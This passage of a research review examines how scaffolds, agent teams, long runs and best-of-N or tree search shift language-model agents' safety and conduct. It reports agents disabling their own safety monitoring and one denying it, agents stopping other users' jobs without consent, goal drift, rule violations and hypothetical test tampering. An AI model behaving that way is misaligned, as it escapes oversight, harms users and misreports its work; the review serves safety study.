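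A further experiment by Gringras supports this explanation. It compared chains that made the same four calls but gave different instructions. Neutral wording changed accuracy on bias questions by less than 4 points in every model, while forceful instructions to check for bias lowered it in all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). The wording inside a scaffold can therefore affect answers more than the number of steps does. The resulting errors come from excessive caution, which makes answers worse but is not the kind of misconduct that the tool-call studies measured.

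The same scaffold can also move models in opposite directions. Under map-reduce, the share of sycophancy questions on which Opus resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The two changes differ by 35.6 points, yet the average over all the models tested rose by only 0.4 points.

One possible reason is how each model split up the questions. Opus included the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions about half the time, and Llama 4 about a quarter of the time. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 18.7% of cases when those details were present and 46.0% when they were absent, and Llama 4 did so in 12.4% and 35.8%. Splitting the question may have shielded Llama 4 from the user's opinion more often than it shielded Opus. However, this is only a correlation that Gringras found after the fact, and the last call included the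 user's opinion in any case.

Gringras built the software mainly with Opus, which was also one of the models tested. With Opus excluded, the map-reduce loss is smaller but still 5.6 points.

### Why both sets of results can hold

The tool-call studies found large differences, while Gringras found almost none for two common wrappers. These results are compatible because the studies differ in what they asked of the models and in what the tools could do:

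| Study | Main requests | Tools | What counted as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena and Teixeira | Attempts to obtain restricted data | Simulated records and data exports | A forbidden call |
| Gupta and colleagues | Harmful requests, each also put in chat | Simulated trades, transfers, records and filings | A forbidden call |
| Yu | Financial transactions under fixed rules | Simulated transactions | Breaking a rule |
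| Nawal and colleagues | Harmful tasks linked to a web page | Read-only page retrieval | A harmful answer, with calls counted separately |
| Gringras | Mostly multiple-choice questions | Calculator, text search and scratchpad | A wrong, biased or sycophantic answer, or a wrong decision about refusing |

Gringras's ReAct wrapper gave models little opportunity to act differently from what they said. None of its tools could harm anyone, and models called a tool in only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with complete records. The wrapper ran the model again only after a tool call, so about three-quarters of these runs amounted to a single answer to a slightly different prompt.

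Only 125 of the 2,617 test items were harmful requests that the model should refuse. If a scaffold had cut the refusal rate on those by 40 points and changed nothing else, the pooled score would have fallen by only 1.9 points, which is inside the 2-point margin that Gringras treated as negligible. A twentyfold rise in test tampering, from 0.1% to 2% of runs, would also fall within that margin.

The tool-call studies have the opposite limitation. Most used requests a model should refuse, often with added pressure, so they provide little evidence about how models behave in ordinary work. For example, an agent that wrongly fetches patient records because a user keeps asking may never tamper with a test while fixing a login bug.

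The evidence supports a limited form of each view. Answers to questions about bias, facts and opinions mostly stay the same when a wrapper shows the model the whole question and doesn't press it to reconsider. Refusals of harmful requests carry over much less reliably when the model can act, even on the first turn. This drop in refusals fits the argument about unfamiliar inputs, and it can happen without errors accumulating.

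### Teams that share one task

A scaffold can also divide a job among several copies of a model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. The comparison was run with each of five Claude models, and every member of a team used the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both on the test set, so they had to choose between safety and cost. The set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445. Staying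 within $1,000 allowed only 14 treatments, enough for at most half the cases.

Every program was scored on the same test patients, so a change in question format can't explain the difference. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A second task was to build a news recommender when the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A small gap on one task therefore didn't mean the same model would have a small gap on the other.

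Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group do less about a problem because it seems to be someone else's job. With the login fault, one agent might write the password check and another the error messages, while nobody tries to log in with an empty password. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it was harming patients, or tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often.

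A statistical analysis estimated that these three behaviours (testing, noticing and fixing) explain about 84% of the gap. Across models, single agents' programs caught 24.1 percentage points more of the cases than teams' programs did. Adjusting for the behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

The model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which might have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. A correlation of this kind also can't prove the cause. Changing the team's organisation is a better test:

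- Having coders review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to focus on safety.
- Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close it either.
- Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26.4 points on average. The effect was uneven across models.
- Adding a written safety specification from the manager to the safety lead raised the gain to 31.8 points, and only this combination worked reliably.

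The specification alone added 15.2 points, but it didn't make agents test the program more often. The researchers infer that it made the coders more cautious within their own parts. Their explanation is less convincing for the recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only in Opus 4.7. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most other models.

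A team that missed more sepsis cases may have come closer to the cost target, so it wasn't necessarily breaking its instructions. The study treats the single agent's choice as the standard, and someone who gave more weight to cost could disagree. Not testing the finished program is also partly a failure of competence.

Still, the result complicates the idea that well-learned behaviour carries over. The paper suggests that the coders kept to their assigned parts because models learn to follow specifications closely. This usually good habit seems to have carried over to the team, where it got in the way of another good habit, checking whether the system would harm anyone.

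### Separate agents for separate users

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each work for a different person but share a resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging code, and group orders or bookings. In each scenario, they compared a team of these agents with a single coordinator serving everyone.

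Teams that could exchange messages did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5 under the shared computing budget, the team completed work worth 30% of the best achievable value, and the coordinator completed 64%. In the merge queue, the figures were 81% and 92%. Larger teams often did less. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

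These are mostly measures of competence, and one result shows why they can't replace measures of conduct. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The group usually scored higher in runs with such interference than in other runs of the same scenario.

The agents also made unsupported claims about people. A model judge found at least one in 58% of Opus 5 team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 team runs on group orders and bookings. Paliskara and colleagues didn't check these judgments against human ones. The figures cover only teams, so we can't tell whether a coordinator would have made fewer such claims.

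Other failures that look like disregard for a user came from the scaffold. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. In at least 94% of completed team runs, someone sent the request to the agent placing the final order. But the scaffold's message delivery meant that this agent could place the order before the request reached its context. The request was in the agent's context in only 47% to 67% of runs. When it was missing, the order met it far less often.

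The researchers then reran the failed runs. With no changes, Opus 5 honoured the request in 45.5% of reruns, so chance explains part of any improvement. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the figure rose to 73.1%. The model had often acted without information that the scaffold should have given it, as with the answer options missing from map-reduce.

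## Do departures grow over a long run?

A scaffold can change a model's behavior on the first turn. If errors also compound, the risk of failure per turn should rise later in the run. Long runs do fail more often than short ones, but that would happen even if the risk per turn were constant.

### Rising risk or just more turns

To tell the two apart, researchers need to know on which turn each run first went wrong. They can then calculate what statisticians call the hazard for each stretch of turns, which is the number of runs that first went wrong there divided by the number that were still clean when the stretch began. The table compares two imaginary agents over 1,000 runs of 40 turns. Agent A has a 1% risk of breaking a rule on each turn. Agent B's risk per turn is 0.4% for the first ten turns, 0.8% for the next ten, 1.2% for the ten after that, and 1.6% for the last ten.

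| Turns | A: clean at the start | A: first violation here | B: clean at the start | B: first violation here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1,000 | 96 (9.6%) | 1,000 | 39 (3.9%) |
| 11–20 | 904 | 86 (9.6%) | 961 | 74 (7.7%) |
| 21–30 | 818 | 78 (9.6%) | 887 | 101 (11.4%) |
| 31–40 | 740 | 71 (9.6%) | 786 | 117 (14.9%) |

Both agents break a rule in 331 runs, so the total can't distinguish them. A quicker check is to compare the shares of runs still clean after 20 and 40 turns. If the risk is constant, the share after 40 is the square of the share after 20. A has 81.8% of its runs clean after 20 turns, and 0.818² is 0.669, which matches the 66.9% still clean after 40. B has 88.7% clean after 20 turns, so a constant risk would leave 78.7% clean after 40, but only 66.9% are.

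Pooling different tasks can hide a rise in risk. Suppose half of the tasks have a 2% risk on every turn and the other half have none. The risky runs drop out early, so the pooled hazard falls from 9.1% over the first ten turns to 6.5% over the last ten, even though each task's risk stays constant. Later turns may also be harder than early ones, which produces a rise unrelated to past errors. The best experiments therefore keep the task and the turn the same and change only the history. Where that isn't possible, researchers can at least estimate the risk at each step separately, as *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does for 20-step episodes.

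The pooling problem has already caused confusion about how agents fail. The evaluation organisation METR plots how often an agent completes tasks against how long those tasks take a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task takes a person explains the curve. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves can't support that conclusion, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

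Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk per minute rises during a run. Let H(t) be the risk that builds up over a task of t minutes, and Z the difficulty of that task, so that one run succeeds with probability exp(−Z × H(t)). Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2 × Z × H(t)). If the risk per minute is constant, 2H(t) equals H(2t), so two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If the risk per minute grows in proportion to time, H(t) grows with t², and two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one on an 85-minute task. So if two successes on a task are as likely as one success on a task less than twice as long, that points to a rising risk per minute.

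In METR's first data release, Zhao found a shift of less than one doubling for all five frontier models. In a later release, the result depended on how the human times were obtained. The method also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued, which METR's data can't confirm. A loose match between human time and difficulty could produce the same pattern. The data record whether agents completed their tasks, so they measure competence.

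### How far students move from their expert

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured covariate shift in bug-fixing agents. Their students were two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had learned by imitating Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The measurement had four steps:

1. They chose 10 software faults at random and collected 50 runs from each model.
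2. At every turn, they used an embedding model, which places similar texts close together, to turn the whole history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to groups of ten such lists, separately for student and expert.
4. They computed the Fréchet distance between the student's and the expert's distributions, which grows if their averages move apart or their spreads differ.

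The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed close to each other throughout, so the growth wasn't just a result of longer histories.

This is good evidence that students reach situations their training didn't cover, but it doesn't show that they make errors more often there. A history includes everything that happened, so an early difference, such as opening the wrong file, remains in every later measurement. New differences arising at a constant rate could also make the histories diverge steadily.

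The same paper tested a remedy based on DAgger. The student worked for a random number of turns, up to 30, and the expert then took over and finished the task. The researchers kept the runs that passed the tests and trained the student only on the expert's part. This improved results on SWE-bench Verified over ordinary imitation by a relative 14% for the smaller model and 13% for the larger. With about 1,900 training runs, half of them corrected by the expert, the larger model solved 23 more of the benchmark's 500 problems than with 2,000 ordinary expert runs.

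If students needed the most help late in a run, training on later takeovers should have helped them more. Students trained on takeovers in the first 6 turns solved 31.0% of faults, and those trained on takeovers after turn 15 solved 32.6%. The difference is eight faults, too few to show much about when students start to go wrong.

### A model's own errors in its context

A simpler task gives clearer evidence of a rising error rate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so it tests only whether the model can carry out a known procedure. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already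 wrong.

Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take about 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69). Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so the early failures don't just reflect a lower constant accuracy.

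Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the history was fully correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, while smaller ones had lost some accuracy. Errors in the history lowered accuracy in the large models too, and more errors lowered it further. Accuracy was always measured on turn 100, so the errors themselves must have caused this drop.

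Thinking removed the effect. When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they were equally accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the correct result instead of continuing a pattern. They also seemed to work out each turn afresh, since their reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped a model without thinking, although this suits a task where only the latest total matters. Asking models to recheck their earlier work gave mixed results, because the checks used up context and sometimes introduced new errors.

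*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026), a follow-up, separated the parts of a similar task. Qwen3-8B processed 400 ledger records one at a time, with thinking off. For each record, it had to copy a code and add two numbers, which Serval calls local processing. It also had to add one to a counter and report whether the code had appeared before.

The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps. Local processing went wrong on about 0.4% of steps throughout, although the data are also consistent with a moderate rise. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. Part of this rise came from the design, since a repeat from 150 or 300 records back can only occur late. In the second half, the model did no worse on repeats from 5 or 40 records back, but it reported new codes as repeats much more often.

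The counter was less robust than its perfect score suggests. Inserting irrelevant text before each record made it fail in all 20 runs. In another test, Serval raised one past counter value by ten, and the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. An outside reminder of the true value before each record corrected the count within two steps.

The model kept adding one each time and made no new mistake, though a count of wrong lines would make this look like a sudden collapse. An agent that wrongly believes another part of the site already checks for empty passwords could fail in the same way, producing many bad patches from one error.

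These results all concern competence. They show that models can repeat or build on their own mistakes in arithmetic and record-keeping, but not whether models do the same with misconduct.

### Goal drift

Studies of goal drift bear more directly on alignment because they test whether an agent keeps pursuing its assigned goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), four models managed a simulated share portfolio with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. News reports and emails pushed them towards the opposite goal. In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue the opposite goal as a temporary step and then return to its assigned one.

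This version helps separate the two explanations because the researchers always scored the ten steps after the switch, however long the first phase lasted. Drift was greater after longer first phases, and a larger number of scored steps can't explain that increase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception and kept to its goal almost perfectly even after a 64-step first phase.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced only the agent's replies in that phase with random text, drift grew with the number of random replies. Models therefore seem to copy the pattern of their earlier replies, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

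Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. This is evidence that departures don't build up steadily, at least over runs of this length.

To test whether models that don't drift on their own would recover from drift, Menon and colleagues had them take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. An agent could inherit a history like this in real use. *History Anchors* (2026) notes that earlier actions in an agent's log may come from a faulty planner, a less aligned model or an attacker who forged them.

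Bad histories don't always have this effect. In a second simulation, where agents ordered the queue in an emergency room, nearly all the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. This simulation also shows why drift isn't the same as misalignment. The agents' assigned goal was to put insured patients first, but they faced pressure to treat the sickest first, so those that drifted arguably behaved better.

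Models may also be getting better at resisting deliberate attacks during long runs. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer runs. However, goal drift can occur without the hostile user that a jailbreak requires.

### Rules after many turns

Agents follow some rules less reliably as the context fills up, even if nothing has gone wrong. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares requirements with prohibitions during ordinary, harmless work. Models nearly always began replies with a required status line, however long the context was, but broke prohibitions more often as it grew. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four models with data on individual rules, and absent in Gemma 4 31B.

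The rate of violations rises, but the cause appears to be the amount of text, not the agent's earlier errors. The pattern could also mislead a monitor, because an agent that still prints its status line seems to be following instructions even when it has begun to ignore a ban on deleting files.

Shortening the context can increase violations if the rule is lost. In *Governance Decay* (2026), no model broke the rule while its full text was in the context. After the software replaced the history with a summary once, the violation rate was 30%. It was 0% when the rule survived the summary and 38% when it didn't. The rule survived 88% of the time when summaries were limited to 300 words, but only 23% when they were limited to 15.

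The risk on each turn would then jump at one point instead of rising gradually. Long runs would still be more dangerous, because they require more summaries. If each summary independently had a 12% chance of dropping the rule, the chance of losing it within five summaries would be about 47% (1 − 0.88⁵).

### Correct decisions that lead to violations

An agent's history can cause a violation even if every earlier decision was right. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small models a queue of ten requests, such as deleting files. The seventh file was under a legal hold, so the agent had to keep it. In one version of the queue, the third file had been under a similar hold that had since been lifted, so deleting it was correct. The other version was identical except that the third file was an ordinary one.

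All 13 models broke the rule more often after the file with the lifted hold than after an ordinary file. The increase was statistically significant in 11 of them, and its size varied widely. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning avoided a violation in 94.5% of runs after an ordinary file but in 47.1% after one with a lifted hold, while Seed-OSS-36B fell from 100% to 99.7%.

The restricted file always came seventh, so extra turns can't explain the increase. The increase also doesn't appear to keep growing, since one correct deletion was enough to produce it and three more added little.

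The character view predicts that misconduct stays level unless the history already contains some, and here the history contained none. Its proponents could reply that these violations were honest mistakes. Most of the models that Tian and colleagues asked said, before deleting the file, that they were allowed to delete it. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect. The failure therefore lies somewhere between a failure of competence and a failure of alignment.

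In the same study, a second agent in the cloud sends requests to the small model and can repeat a refused request in a fresh session. The small model then has no memory of the earlier refusal, so each attempt carries the same risk, and the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of attempts. If the risk is 5% per request, the model is more likely than not to release the restricted item at least once in 14 requests. In tests with ten requests, the most affected model did so in about three-quarters of cases.

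### Persistence and the OpenAI monitoring cases

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The incidents happened during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI didn't count them among its most severe (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). The company suggested that the cause might be benign over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) also describes the cause as unknown.

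Experiments suggest that over-persistence is a plausible cause. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents long tasks that they couldn't complete without breaking a documented constraint. Persistence, the tendency to keep working until a task is done, raised violations from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. The rate returned to roughly its original level when the user asked for the basis of each action, but not when the user was silent or trusting. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which covers 12 models, persistence raised violations of rules stated by the user from 4.7% to 8.5%, and of rules found in documents from 32.2% to 43.6%.

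These increases don't show that the risk per step rises during a run, because a persistent agent may also take more steps. At a constant risk per step, about 2.5 times as many steps would raise the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%, since ln(1 − 0.583) / ln(1 − 0.292) ≈ 2.5.

Two incidents at OpenAI can't show whether departures grow over a long run either. To estimate the risk per turn, we would need to know when each agent first interfered with the monitoring and how many similar runs had no interference. The denial fits the prediction that one act of misconduct leads to another, but it would also fit an agent that had misread its permissions from the start and gave an inaccurate report for the same reason.

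## What repeated sampling and tree search do to real models

Search can cause harm even on the first turn. The probability that it returns a bad output is a product:

P(bad output used) = P(bad output among the draws) × P(selector picks it, given that it is there)

The first factor is exposure and the second is selection. Most safety studies measure only exposure. Exposure equals the overall risk only if the selector always picks the bad output, or if someone searches all the draws for it.

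### Harmful answers among 10,000 draws

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 requests that a model should refuse, such as help with a deceptive email to obtain banking details. The requests were worded plainly, with no attempt to get around a refusal. Each model gave 10,000 responses to every request, and another model judged which were harmful. For comparison, each model also gave one response per request under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

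| Model | Requests with a harmful response, greedy decoding | Requests with at least one in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Models' safety rankings can change with the number of responses sampled per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples. A model that is safer when sampled once may therefore be the riskier choice for a product that samples thousands of times.

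Greedy decoding isn't the same as one ordinary draw, so part of the jump may come from the change in temperature. But at a fixed temperature, the share of requests with a harmful response kept rising as the number of draws increased.

The judge's errors matter more at this scale. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would find a "harmful" output for about 63% of requests, even if the model never produced one. But the judge flagged Olmo's responses on only 17.9% of requests, so if it errs equally often on every request, its error rate on those responses can't be much above 2 in 100,000. A similar error rate would explain less than half of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%.

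These results help with the disagreement about p, the chance that a single draw is bad. For Llama-3.1-8B, p is probably around one in 10,000 or higher on most of these requests, which is high enough to matter in a large search. For Olmo, 82% of requests produced nothing harmful in 10,000 draws, so p is probably below 3 in 10,000 on each of those. Models of similar size can therefore differ greatly in how often they produce rare harmful answers. All five are small models that don't reason before answering, and the requests were for harmful help, so we can't infer from these figures how often a current agent would tamper with the login tests.

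### Estimating rare outputs with fewer draws

Drawing 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. The idea is to sample from a second model, q, that produces the bad outputs much more often, and then correct for the difference. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge calls response y bad and 0 otherwise. With k draws from q, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/k) × Σ [ π(y | x) / q(y | x) ] × h(y)

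Each bad output's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second model. Suppose the original model tampers with the login tests in one of every 10,000 patches, and the second model does so in half of them. Of 500 patches from the second model, about 250 tamper with the tests. Their average weight is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, which is 0.0001. A sample of 500 patches from the original model would contain no tampering about 95% of the time.

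Angell and colleagues matched the results of 10,000 ordinary draws using 10 to 20 times fewer draws. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, and it helped most when the behaviour was rare.

The estimation method requires access to the model's weights, and the second model has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original usually tampers by deleting a test, while the second model nearly always loosens a condition, the estimate will usually be too low. Comparing the estimate with 10,000 ordinary samples also can't confirm rates far below one in 10,000, because that many samples will seldom include such a rare failure.

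The estimated probability of a harmful response to one prompt may not hold for a slightly different prompt. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning, and the probability often shifted by orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the worst rewording. Over 16 draws, the chance of at least one harmful response would be 0.3% with the original wording and nearly 100% with the worst. Scaffolds often reword and wrap requests, so a tail probability measured in chat may be of little use for predicting what a search inside a scaffold will find.

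### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Developers also need to know about prompts they haven't tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour in question. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set.
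2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n should exceed, and convert that score back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The factor is 1.5, and the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. If a product drew 100 responses to the worst query in 10,000, exposure would be about 19%.

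The main test used requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, they came that close 72% of the time. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

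Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings. A second test covered misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many system prompts, and the forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. However, the model only answered multiple-choice questions about what it would do, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider such answers a poor guide to what an agent does.

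That study used models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tested newer models and found a serious weakness in the forecasts. They applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

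They trace such errors to two assumptions: that the scores stay close to the straight line far beyond the test data, and that the test set contains the kinds of query that turn out worst in deployment. If one query in 50,000 is of an especially risky kind, a test of 1,000 queries will probably miss it, and the line will describe only the other kinds.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares ways to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in very small models. A method that tends to overestimate did best when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, as one might in a safety audit.

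*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which developers generate new responses to a sample of real traffic and count the misbehaviour. Inconsistencies in this resampling affected the estimates more than changes in what users asked did. Possible causes include differences in the sampling software and poor simulations of tools that keep state. The developers had therefore measured a slightly different T(π) from the one they deployed.

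### The same draws with a different selector

Whether an unsafe draw reaches the user depends on the selector. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) kept the draws fixed and changed only the selector. They drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour. A safety filter removed the responses it flagged as unsafe, and a reward model picked the best of the rest. A separate classifier then checked whether the chosen response was unsafe.

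The selector can pick an unsafe response either because no safe response passed the filter or because the reward model ranked the unsafe one above every safe one that did.

| | One draw | 256 draws, Beaver reward model | 256 draws, Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response returned | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe response had passed the filter | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe response outranked a safe one | – | 11.7% | 5.3% |

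The percentages leave out cases where the filter rejected every response, and the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. Drawing 256 responses instead of one can only increase the chance that at least one unsafe response gets through the filter. Yet the risk to the user rose with one reward model and fell with the other. Angell and colleagues' method would give the same exposure for both systems.

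A worse selector can make the effect extreme. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 1% of responses were unsafe but passed the filter, and their reward scores were five times as noisy as those of safe responses. The share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws. Gui and colleagues warn about this case in their theoretical work.

Some selectors may have little effect on how often a model's responses are misaligned. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the share of misaligned responses from a reward-hacking version of Llama-3.1-8B varied by less than 10 percentage points between the lowest-scoring tenth of responses and the highest. Selecting responses by these scores should therefore change the model's conduct very little. But comparing tenths can't reveal a problem confined to the very top of the ranking, and the very top matters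 most when N is large.

### How tree search loses correct answers

Tree search applies the selector to partial results, so a poor selector can change exposure as well as selection.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied this with beam search on mathematics problems. At each step, a model with 7 billion parameters proposed eight continuations for each partial solution, and a verifier chose which to keep. They compared this search with repeated sampling that produced the same number of finished solutions. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

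Search was far ahead when each method produced one solution, in one case by more than 20 percentage points. In the examples described, repeated sampling overtook it at between 4 and 16 solutions and led by about 5 to 30 points at 32. The table gives search's advantage over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for one of the models with a verifier that estimates whether a partial solution will end correctly.

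| Problems | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Search lost this comparison even though it generated many more partial solutions. To find out why, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and checked whether it could still lead to a correct answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the model had produced at least one usable partial solution at every step, but at some step the verifier discarded all the usable ones. The verifier failed most often when few of the candidates were usable.

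Small verifier errors add up in tree search, as errors do in a long agent run. If a verifier keeps at least one usable path 95% of the time at each step, a usable path survives ten steps only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Repeated sampling avoids this problem because it doesn't discard partial solutions, so a correct solution that looks unpromising halfway through can still be completed.

That result concerns the competence of older models. More recent work on evolutionary search shows a similar pattern. In evolutionary search, software keeps a collection of programs, has a model rewrite the high-scoring ones and scores the results. According to *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), independent sampling can often match evolutionary search at a fraction of the computation.

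Better selectors delay the problem. In *SWE-World* (2026), choosing among a coding agent's eight attempts raised its success rate from 55.0% to 68.2% with one verifier, but only to 59.4% and 59.6% with two others. With one of the weaker verifiers, the success rate stopped rising after about five attempts. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that the remaining room for improvement is in the selector, since the agents already generate better attempts than the ones it chooses.

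The same mechanism could affect conduct. Suppose an honest fix for the login fault starts with a long reorganisation of the code, and a critic rates those first steps poorly. The search would drop the honest fixes early, and the only remaining patches that pass the tests might be ones that tamper with the tests. This could happen even if the critic would never rate a tampered patch above a finished honest one. Wachi and colleagues suspect that adaptive searches amplify safety errors more than independent draws do, but their results don't cover such searches.

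### Search that exploits the tests

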